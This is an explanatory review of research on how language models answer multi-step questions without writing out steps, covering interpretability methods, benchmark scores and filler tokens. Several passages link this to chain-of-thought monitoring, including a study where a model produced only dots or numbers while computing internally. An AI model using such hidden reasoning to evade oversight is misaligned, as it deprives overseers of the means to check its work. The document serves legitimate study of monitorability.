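# Latent Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models, and How Training from Scratch Differs from Fine-Tuning

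## The question and the tools used to answer it

In latent multi-step reasoning, a language model computes an answer using intermediate results that it represents internally but does not write out. A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of the song "Imagine" can first write that John Lennon performed it and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. A model can also answer "Yoko Ono" immediately, but the reply then doesn't show how it reached the answer. It may have identified Lennon internally and then recalled who his spouse was, or it may have learned a direct association between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono from texts that mention both.

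The song question is a two-hop question, meaning it joins two facts through an entity it doesn't name. That entity, here Lennon, is called the bridge entity. A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without using the bridge entity. Most experiments on latent reasoning test whether a model uses the bridge entity or a shortcut, which requires some way of looking inside the model.

### One forward pass

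A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector for each token position, called the hidden state at that position. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer does two things. An attention step brings information into a position from that position and earlier ones. A small feed-forward network (usually called an MLP) then transforms each position separately. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the update as two equations. With h for the hidden state before the layer, and Norm for a rescaling of the vector, they amount to:

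a = h + Attn(Norm(hidden states at this and earlier positions))

new h = a + MLP(Norm(a))

Both steps add something to the old vector without changing its number of entries, so a vector from the middle of the stack has the same format as one from the end. The tools described below depend on this shared format, which lets a researcher read a middle vector with the part of the model that normally reads the final one, or move a vector from one run into another.

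After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by its output matrix, U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token and appends it to the input for the next pass.

In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", two positions matter most. At the token "Imagine", the model has already read "the performer of", so it could retrieve Lennon there. It has to produce the answer at "is". Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built their analysis in *Hopping Too Late* around these two positions, and much of the later evidence concerns what information the hidden states there contain and after which layer it appears.

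### Why the number of layers is a limit

In the song question, the model cannot look up Lennon's spouse until it has identified Lennon. Within one pass, information moves only upward through the layers and rightward along the text, so the second lookup can fail if the facts are stored in the wrong order, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains. If the fact about the song is in layer 20 and the fact about the marriage is in layer 10, the model identifies Lennon only after passing the layer where it could have looked up his spouse. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, or somewhat more often, since a model may store some facts in more than one place.

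Writing a step down removes the problem. Once the model has produced the token "Lennon", that token enters again at the first layer, so the second lookup can use every layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that in an ordinary transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written token. They measure how much a model can do between one readable token and the next by breaking the computation into simple operations, mostly on two numbers at a time, and finding the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel do not lengthen the chain. They call the chain's length the opaque serial depth.

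For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate by hand an upper bound of 11,662 at the longest input the model accepts. Only 340 of that total depends on the length of the input. A longer prompt therefore gives the model far more material to process in parallel and almost no extra room for steps that depend on each other. (A depth in the thousands sounds generous, but retrieving a single fact uses up a good many of these small operations.)

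Theory also supports the limit. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve problems whose chain of necessary steps grows with the input. Two examples are deciding whether a string holds an odd or even number of ones, and whether two points in a graph are connected. Such proofs concern inputs that grow without end, so they leave open whether a model with 32 or 80 layers (the range that Biran and colleagues examined) can manage two steps, or five. Such a model has enough layers for two steps, but only experiments can show whether training puts the right facts in the right layers and gets the model to connect them.

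### Two places where unwritten steps could occur

Within a single forward pass, a model can carry out successive steps only in successive layers. To reason this way, it would have to represent Lennon in the hidden states of some layer and Yoko Ono in those of a later one.

Latent reasoning can also happen across passes, but only in models modified to allow it. At the end of a pass, such a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of picking a token, as in the method called Coconut. This vector is called a continuous thought, or latent token. Like a written token, each continuous thought sends the computation back to the first layer, but nobody can simply read it. If we assume the thoughts are not interpretable, the measure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of thoughts. Ten thoughts in a model like Gemma 3 27B would raise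 the bound from under 12,000 to roughly 117,000.

Evidence about reasoning within a single forward pass does not carry over to reasoning with continuous thoughts, or vice versa. A model could be very bad at joining two facts within a pass but do well with continuous thoughts. It could also not use the continuous thoughts available to it, because it already found the answer in the layers of the first pass.

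The difference matters to people who oversee AI models by reading their chain of thought, because this monitoring is most dependable when a model cannot do the difficult part of a task without writing it down. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions for this reason: if models could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, the far longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm would probably have to appear in text. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose that developers calculate and publish a version of the depth measure for their models. No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 on their scale, and they expect that figure to rise slowly unless developers adopt continuous thoughts or similar designs. They also note that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September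 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear. A deeper architecture is one explanation that fits the public evidence, though OpenAI's chief scientist has put the depth of its current models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth only limits how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and does not show whether a trained model reasons that way.

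### The logit lens

The simplest way to look for Lennon is to take the hidden state at "Imagine" after some middle layer and treat it as if it were the final one. This is the logit lens:

p = softmax(U h)

Here h is the hidden state, U is the model's output matrix, and p gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually apply the model's final rescaling to h first. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes p as what the model would predict if all the later layers added nothing.

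A single reading means little, since "John" is a common word and may well get some probability for unrelated reasons. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) therefore compared readings from the phrase describing the bridge entity with readings from altered phrases that no longer pointed to it. Each reading was the log probability of the first token of the entity's name, taken at the last token of the phrase. For the song question, this would mean replacing "Imagine" with a song by somebody else, or "the performer of" with a different relation (one of their substitutes was "a plagiarist of"). If "John" is more probable in the original version than in the altered ones, the description has raised the model's internal recall of Lennon.

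A positive result of this sort shows that the hidden state leans towards the word, but not that the later layers use that information.

A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the lens only detects information that lies along the directions the output matrix uses for words. An early layer may represent Lennon in another form that later layers convert. Biran and colleagues found cases like this with a different method, Patchscopes, in which they inserted a hidden state into a separate prompt designed to make the model generate a name and description of whatever was inserted. This often recovered the bridge entity from early layers where it was not among the lens's top words. The lens also decodes only one token at a time, so "John" would look the same for Lennon, Coltrane or Legend.

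The order in which words become detectable across layers also doesn't establish the order of computation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that information from a later hop can become available at the last token out of the expected layer order. The results suggest that this early information is a rough hint about which answer to select. It can still affect the final prediction, more so in weaker models and on questions with more hops. Finding Yoko Ono in a lower layer than Lennon would therefore not by itself refute two-step reasoning, nor would the opposite order prove it.

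### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, often just one matrix, that a researcher trains to read a particular quantity from hidden states without using the output matrix.

To look for Lennon with a probe, researchers would run the model on questions about thousands of songs, save the hidden state at each title after, say, layer 10, and label each saved vector with the performer's name. They would then train the probe to predict the labels, leaving the model unchanged, and test it on songs that were not in the training set. If the probe predicts the right performers for the new songs, the hidden states after layer 10 contain enough information to identify the performers. A probe can pick up information that the logit lens misses because the directions it reads are learned during training.

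Because of that freedom, a probe can do the last step of reasoning itself, and the researcher then credits it to the model. For example, a hidden state that represents "British rock ballad of 1971" might be enough for a well-trained probe to guess Lennon, even if the model never retrieved him. Biran and colleagues preferred Patchscopes to trained classifiers for a related reason. If the model can extract the entity from the vector in one prompt, there is some reason to think it can do so while answering the question.

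Even when the model did compute the information, it may make no use of it. There is good reason to take this seriously. Yang and colleagues found substantial evidence that models recall the bridge entity and only moderate evidence that stronger recall improves the second step. A sharper case comes from continuous thoughts. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, could read the final answer from the continuous thoughts of models fine-tuned to produce them. When they took those thoughts away, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The answer was there, plain to see, and almost nothing depended on it. (These authors speak of "probing", but they read the vectors through the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does, and not through a separately trained classifier. The term has both uses in this literature.)

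### Activation patching

Testing whether a hidden state affects the answer requires changing that state. Activation patching does this with three runs, which *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) labels clean, corrupted and patched. Suppose the clean prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and the corrupted prompt replaces "Imagine" with "Halo", a song by Beyoncé, whose husband is Jay-Z. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the corrupted prompt, which should produce "Jay-Z". In the third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces the hidden state at one position, after one layer, with the one saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then process the changed state.

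If the answer changes to "Yoko Ono", the transplanted vector was sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. The transplant can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, and the original direction denoising. Noising tests which states break the correct answer when replaced, so it comes closer to identifying the states the model needs.

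Partial effects are common, which makes a score useful. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, take the margin M by which the correct token outscores its strongest rival and compute

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

If the margin for "Yoko" is 4 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, and a patch raises it to −1, the recovery is one half, but the answer is still wrong. This result suggests that the patched state contributes to the answer and that something else does too. Dura and colleagues stress that restoring an answer does not show that a component is necessary, so they also set the outputs of the same components to zero and checked whether the model still reasoned correctly.

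A separate problem is working out what the patch transfers. Just above the embedding matrix, the hidden state at "Imagine" holds little more than the song's title. Patching it in there will also change the answer to "Yoko Ono", but only because it swaps one title for the other, so we learn nothing about Lennon. A better source prompt would have only Lennon in common with the "Imagine" prompt. For example, one could take the hidden state at the end of the description in "The birthplace of the author of In His Own Write is" (Lennon wrote that book) and put it into the question about "Halo". If the model now answers "Yoko Ono", it is hard to see what the vector could have contributed other than Lennon. The strength of a patching result therefore depends a good deal on which two prompts the experimenter chose.

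Patching can also put the model into a condition that it never reaches by itself. One way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of the key word, which makes the word unlike any input from training. A patch may then restore the answer only because it removes the noise, and *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* warns against treating such a recovery as a measure of the state's importance. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative evidence that some forms of corruption make models behave abnormally, and recommends swapping in another real token, as with "Halo" above. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because after the patch one position holds a vector from the Lennon question while its neighbours hold vectors from the Beyoncé question, and no ordinary sentence produces that combination.

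Controls can show whether a patch's effect comes from its content or only from disturbing the model. Dura and colleagues inserted random activations, but these did not reproduce the effect of the real ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* uses a finer control, replacing each successful patch with vectors of the same length whose directions range from similar to the original to completely random.

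### Two meanings of superposition

The song has one performer, so there is only one bridge entity to find, but other tasks have several possible next steps. Suppose we are told that every dax is a wug and a zug, and that Rex is a dax, and we have to work out whether Rex is a blicket. The reasoning may reach "blicket" through "wug" or through "zug". A model that writes its steps has to write one of them first, whereas a continuous thought could in principle represent both at once.

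This is superposition in the sense that matters for latent reasoning, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define as a hidden state that "encodes in token space a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". Interpretability researchers also use the word for the way a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. A vector with 768 numbers can represent thousands of features this way, provided that few are active at once. A hidden state can be in superposition in this second sense without representing alternative continuations. For example, it could hold many facts about the wug while giving no weight to the zug.

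Evidence that a model is representing several candidates at once also needs careful interpretation. If the logit lens gives 60 per cent to "wug" and 40 per cent to "zug", the model may be following both branches, or the split may only reflect uncertainty about which one to take. Ordinary next-word prediction often produces such splits. To demonstrate parallel search, an experiment would have to show that later steps build on both candidates, or at least that removing the vector makes the answers worse.

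### Three training routes

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch. Judging that claim requires knowing what else differs between the kinds of model researchers compare.

Results from unmodified pretrained models apply directly to models that people use. But these models are trained on a huge body of general text, and nobody can check with confidence what it contains. Balesni and colleagues mention how hard it is to search a corpus of that size, and a sentence that already contains the answer to the two-hop question could be anywhere in it.

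Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on material the experimenter chooses. This can be invented facts, such as the marriages and birthplaces of fictional characters, or practice in producing continuous thoughts. But the model keeps what it learned earlier, which may favour one way of solving the task over another.

A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and is trained only on the task under study, so the experimenter knows every fact in its training data and how often each one appears. The drawback is that such models are less like real systems. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models with 2 to 12 layers and a vocabulary of 40 tokens, while the smallest pretrained models that Biran and colleagues examined have 32 layers and billions of weights.

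These routes usually differ in more than one way. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues went from fine-tuned models to models trained from scratch, they also simplified the task's vocabulary and switched to a version of the continuous-thought training procedure that never shows the model a complete written chain. Pretraining may still explain the difference between the two groups of models, but comparing them can't establish this on its own, because the other changes were made at the same time.

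## How often models answer two-step factual questions without writing the steps

A model that gets the "Imagine" question wrong may simply not know who performed the song, and then its failure tells us nothing about whether it can join two facts. Press and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2023, as *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts, by defining the compositionality gap. They looked only at two-hop questions for which a model knows both single facts, and asked what share of those it still gets wrong:

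gap = (questions missed despite knowing both facts) / (questions with both facts known)

Suppose we ask a model 100 two-hop questions, along with the 200 single-fact questions behind them. In 60 cases it gets both single facts right. It misses 24 of those 60 two-hop questions, so the gap is 24/60, or 40 per cent. Suppose it also gets 5 of the other 40 two-hop questions right. Those five answers are suspect, because the model missed at least one of the single facts needed to reach the answer through the bridge entity.

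The denominator matters when comparing published figures. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes the gap as the proportion of examples in which a model answers both steps correctly but gets the combined question wrong. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 24 per cent from the same results.

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), their work suggested that a larger model alone would not close the gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirms that the gap persists in more recent models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider set of tasks that includes facts, arithmetic and translation.

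*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a very small test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered nearly every single-fact question correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-fact questions correctly but missed 8 of the combined questions, or 6 with a different phrasing. When the models failed, they typically gave the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

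### Shortcuts and lucky guesses

One of those 20 chains goes from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. A model could take the same shortcut here as with "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, since many texts mention the tower and the city together.

Guessing causes a similar problem. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct answer is the United States, which is a sensible guess even without her birth year because it has hosted the most Summer Games. Both problems make the compositionality gap look smaller than it is.

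The Johansson question comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers who earlier compared logit-lens readings for the bridge entity. Their test, SOCRATES, leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. It also leaves out questions that a model might guess or solve through a partial match between names. For example, a university with "Tokyo" in its name gives away its country. The first filter can only be approximate, since nobody can fully check a leading model's training text.

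Yang and colleagues score models by latent composability, which is in effect 100 per cent minus the compositionality gap, measured on questions without these shortcuts. The best models reach about 80 per cent when the bridge entity is a country but only about 5 per cent when it is a year, a difference that an average over all the questions would hide. Models do considerably better on the test when they can write out a chain of thought.

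Balesni and colleagues interpret the study as showing that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success on two-hop questions about real facts. They therefore used invented facts as a control.

### Why countries work and years do not

Missing knowledge can't explain the difference between countries and years, because latent composability counts only questions for which the model knows both single facts. But the advantage for countries might come from the particular relations tested rather than from countries in general.

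A model could also guess the bridge entity instead of the answer. For example, it could reasonably guess that a film star was born in the United States, then correctly recall the country's capital or currency. But such guesses would have to be right about four times in five to produce the observed score, which seems unlikely unless a very large share of the country questions involve the same country.

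There is some evidence that models' difficulty with years starts at the first hop. Yang and colleagues found that models form an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on the kinds of question they answer well. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why a model would retrieve a country more readily than a year.

Training text may give models more practice at using a country as the starting point for a second lookup. Articles often move from a person or a company to a country, and then to that country's capital or language, but they rarely move from someone's birth year to the host of that year's Olympics. I find this the most plausible of the explanations, but the scores alone do not establish it.

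Another possibility is that numbers make poor bridge entities, perhaps because a model cannot easily use a number it has just recalled to look up something else. Results from newer models are evidence against a strong version of this idea.

### Scores of recent models

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions where the intermediate answer is often a number. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would have had a reason to connect Tesla with radon.

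To control for memorisation, Greenblatt joined facts so unrelated that a direct association is unlikely, whereas Yang and colleagues tried to exclude pairs that might have appeared together. He designed each type of question so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent, and applied the same rule to the intermediate values. He also avoided phrases that could function as names. "The 17th US president" is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so a question about that president's birthday would effectively have only one hop.

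Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, correctly answered 99.7 per cent of the single-hop questions, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. The questions are therefore answerable, and at least this model can recall the facts they require.

Without written steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46 per cent of the two-hop questions and 18 per cent of the three-hop questions. When Greenblatt added filler tokens (extra tokens with no useful content) between the question and the answer, these scores rose to 60 and 34 per cent. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini 3 Pro is about as accurate as Opus 4.5 on the single facts, its compositionality gap on two-hop questions is roughly 54 per cent without filler and 40 per cent with it.

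Hidden reasoning may have inflated Gemini's scores, because Google does not let users switch the model's reasoning off. To guard against this, Greenblatt wrote the beginning of each reply, counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, and limited replies to 20 tokens. He estimates a slightly less than 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores. The model's failure on four-hop questions supports his estimate, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

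Gemini 3 Pro's score of 60 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that numbers cannot serve as bridge entities. Some of the questions require the model to recall an atomic number, add it to 1900 and name the person who won a Nobel Prize in that year. But Gemini 3 Pro is newer than the models Yang and colleagues tested, so years may still have been an obstacle for the older models.

Evidence that practice matters is mixed. When Greenblatt kept only facts he considered more familiar, Claude Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53. He tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which this set left out.

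Newer models are not always better at this. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not reflect what the latest models can do.

### Facts in parallel and facts in sequence

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. As a test, he proposed asking for the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). This requires knowing both facts, but not using one to find the other. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

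Gao's harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without it.

Larger sets of similar questions show the same pattern. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 per cent when it only had to add two numerical facts, which it can look up at the same time. Its score fell to 7.3 per cent when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, because it cannot look up the element until it has the sum. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89.0 to 36.0 per cent.

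Opus 4.5's difficulty with multi-hop questions seems to lie mainly in retrieving facts from its weights at the right points in the sequence of steps, rather than in running out of layers. Greenblatt also gave the model tables containing all the facts it needed, so that it could find each step in the prompt. When he repeated the question and the tables in the prompt, the model solved two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly, and more than 75 per cent of four-hop questions. Matching text in a table is much easier than recalling a fact, so this is not a fair measure of factual reasoning, but it does show that the model can perform several dependent steps before it answers.

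### Filler tokens

Filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, gives the model more positions where it can process the question in parallel. It doesn't let the model write down Lennon or any other intermediate result. The depth calculation for Gemma suggested that longer input adds very little to the number of steps that can depend on one another.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, cite tests in which two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, performed the same with and without filler, but they warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way. In December 2025 Greenblatt reported that when recent models answered mathematics problems without a chain of thought, adding filler or repeating the problem improved their answers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains from filler in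 two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning for chain of thought.

| Task, without written steps | Model | No filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | Greenblatt |
| Two-hop facts | Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | Greenblatt |
| Three-hop facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% | Greenblatt |
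| Three-hop facts | Claude Opus 4 | 5% | 7% | Greenblatt |
| Letter in a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Letter in a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% | Brauer and colleagues |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
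| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |

In the letter task, a model must give, for instance, the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The second step is spelling rather than recalling another fact, so the scores are not comparable with those on Greenblatt's two-hop questions. The equations require no stored facts because the prompt gives every starting value. Filler helped DeepSeek V3 most on the equations.

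The type of filler made little difference as long as it was orderly. Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains when the task was to add a given number to one recalled fact, while scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse. Filler placed before the question did not help, which fits the idea that the model uses the filler positions to process a question it has already read. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

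Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to check that the filler positions carried useful information. They took the stored vectors through which later tokens get information from the filler positions, and moved them from one question to another with the same added number but a different fact. In the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place, and it became the model's actual answer in 13 per cent of cases. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, but information clearly reaches it by other routes too.

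Readings from the equations task suggest that the model uses filler to spread out its usual computation. The intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as they did without filler, but at many positions. With a written chain of thought, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down.

A model can also produce the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, which is trained in written reasoning, not to reason in words, and showed it examples containing filler. It wrote filler in 71 per cent of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 per cent to 39.2 per cent with 25 dots, and to 45.8 per cent with 25 counting tokens. Someone reading the output would have seen only dots or numbers. A logit-lens procedure, assisted by another language model, identified the intermediate values from the hidden states of DeepSeek V3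 and Kimi K2 in 82 to 94 per cent of the correctly answered examples. The researchers had chosen tasks whose intermediate values were easy to name.

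## Where the intermediate answer appears inside a pretrained model

Researchers have studied pretrained models that had no extra training on two-hop questions. They have looked for the layers where a bridge entity such as Lennon appears, and tested whether changing it changes the answer.

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

To test the first hop, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared logit-lens readings to see whether the model recalled, for example, Stevie Wonder when given "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the second hop, they increased that recall and checked whether the model then made better use of what it knew about Wonder. They took the two effects together as a sign of two-step reasoning.

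For some relation types, the models used this route in more than 80 per cent of prompts. Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably, but the average result for the second hop was weaker and did not improve with model size.

One likely reason is that ordinary text often refers to people by description, so completing the first hop, such as working out who "the singer of 'Superstition'" is, helps a model predict the words that follow. A larger model knows more facts and so recognises more descriptions. But the layers after the recall may still be unable to look up Wonder's mother. If a larger model stores more facts but keeps them in the same relative part of the stack, the layers that hold the second fact may still come before the point where the first hop is complete, as in a smaller model.

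The test for the second hop may also miss some successes. If a model already represents Wonder strongly, strengthening that representation might not improve the answer, even if the model depends on it.

### Following the two hops through the layers

Biran and colleagues looked for the layers where each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. For each model, they removed questions it could answer with part of the question missing, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own.

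To find Lennon, they took the hidden state at "Imagine" after each layer and inserted it into the Patchscopes prompt, trying every layer of that prompt and generating three continuations each time. If any continuation named Lennon, they counted him as represented. Even by this generous standard, they found the bridge entity in only 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether the model answered correctly. They searched for the final answer in the same way at the last token, "is".

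The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, counting only questions where it did. The last column gives the share of failed questions that back-patching, a later experiment, could correct at each of the two positions.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at "Imagine", correct questions | Bridge entity at "Imagine", failed questions | Bridge entity at "is", correct questions | Answer at "is", correct questions | Failures repaired at "Imagine" / "is" |
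|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 63% / 62% |

In all six models, the bridge entity becomes readable at "Imagine" at an earlier layer than the answer does at "is". The average gap is about nine layers in LLaMA 2 13B and less than four in LLaMA 3 70B, which has twice as many layers.

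The order is less clear at the last token. In three of the models, the answer becomes readable there before the bridge entity does. The averages come from different subsets of questions, so small differences may mean nothing. But the averages suggest that the last token can receive the information needed for the answer from "Imagine" without first representing Lennon in a form that Patchscopes can decode.

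Information must still pass from "Imagine" to the last token. To find where this happens, Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to "Imagine" across seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also used two other methods to look for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 71 to 97 per cent of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

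They propose that models fail when they identify the bridge entity only after the layers that could have used it. The table supports this only modestly. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones, by between 0.2 layers (LLaMA 2 7B) and three layers (LLaMA 3 8B). In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

### What back-patching repairs

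Biran and colleagues tested their explanation more directly with back-patching, a method that sends a hidden state from a later layer through earlier layers again. They ran a question the model had answered incorrectly and saved the hidden state at one position after a later layer. They then ran the same question again, inserted the saved state at the same position after an earlier layer, and let the model continue. This allows a state that already represents Lennon to pass through layers that may store facts about his marriage, without adding information from outside the question.

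This produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions. The highest figure came from patching Pythia 6.9B at "Imagine".

However, a question counted as repaired if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs for each position. The 66 per cent is therefore the share of failed questions with at least one successful patch, and finding that patch requires knowing the answer. With so many attempts, some patches could succeed by luck, especially when the answer comes from a small set, such as countries. A patch between neighbouring layers may change almost nothing, so the fact that every question the models had already answered correctly still had a successful patch does not rule out lucky repairs.

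In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful patches at the last token came mostly from upper layers and went into lower ones, as the explanation predicts, so luck probably doesn't account for all the repairs. Repeating the test with unrelated vectors would show how much of this pattern could come from any early disturbance.

If back-patching corrects an answer and the correction isn't luck, the model already had all the information it needed but failed to combine it in the original run. This doesn't prove that the original run failed because the intermediate answer appeared too late. The extra processing could help in another way, such as by weakening a wrong answer that had scored higher. Biran and colleagues do not propose back-patching as a practical method, and they expect that writing out the steps would work far better.

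In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tried a version that always moved hidden states in LLaMA 2 7B from layer 15 to layer 8, instead of searching for the best layers. They trained a classifier to choose the positions, and it chose nearly all of them, leaving out mainly start-of-text symbols and full stops. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, accuracy rose from 18.5 to 23.6 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent when the model wrote out a chain of thought.

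That is a gain of five points. In the same model, Biran and colleagues could repair about 40 per cent of failures, but the figures are not directly comparable because the MuSiQue set could include questions whose separate facts the model didn't know. A fixed patch still achieved more than half the gain from written reasoning on the same questions, so sending information back to earlier layers seems to help a little even when nobody picks the best patch.

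### When the bridge entity becomes the answer

A model may also retrieve the right answer and still give the wrong one. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied this in *Back Attention* with prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The word order makes these prompts harder than the song question, because the model reads "Mozart" before the words that specify which relative to retrieve, whereas it reads "Imagine" after the words that ask for the performer.

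One experiment tested LLaMA 2 7B on 568 questions about people, comparing three candidate answers for each. If the question was who Mozart's mother married, the candidates were Leopold, the correct answer; Maria, Mozart's mother and the bridge entity; and Constanze, Mozart's own wife. The model preferred the correct answer in 52.3 per cent of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4 per cent, and the equivalent of Constanze in 5.3 per cent. About 89 per cent of its mistakes therefore came from stopping after the first hop.

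To see why, Yu and colleagues measured how much individual neurons at each position and layer contributed to the final prediction. They found that layers 7 to 20 mostly retrieve general information about a person, while layers 20 to 31 combine it with the relation to produce a name. In the Mozart example, the upper layers at "mother" produce "Maria". When the model fails, this information reaches the last token at around layer 28. The few remaining layers can still use it to raise the score for Leopold, but it directly raises the score for Maria even more.

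This is consistent with Biran and colleagues' view that the information arrives late, but it means the model can output the wrong name even after the second hop has begun. It would also explain why the small models asked for the capital of Hamlet's country tended to answer "Denmark".

The Patchscopes results fit this account too. Biran and colleagues found the correct answer at the last token for 33 to 65 per cent of the questions the models got wrong. Their generous standard may have inflated these figures, but in many failures the model seems to have had the right answer available and given another.

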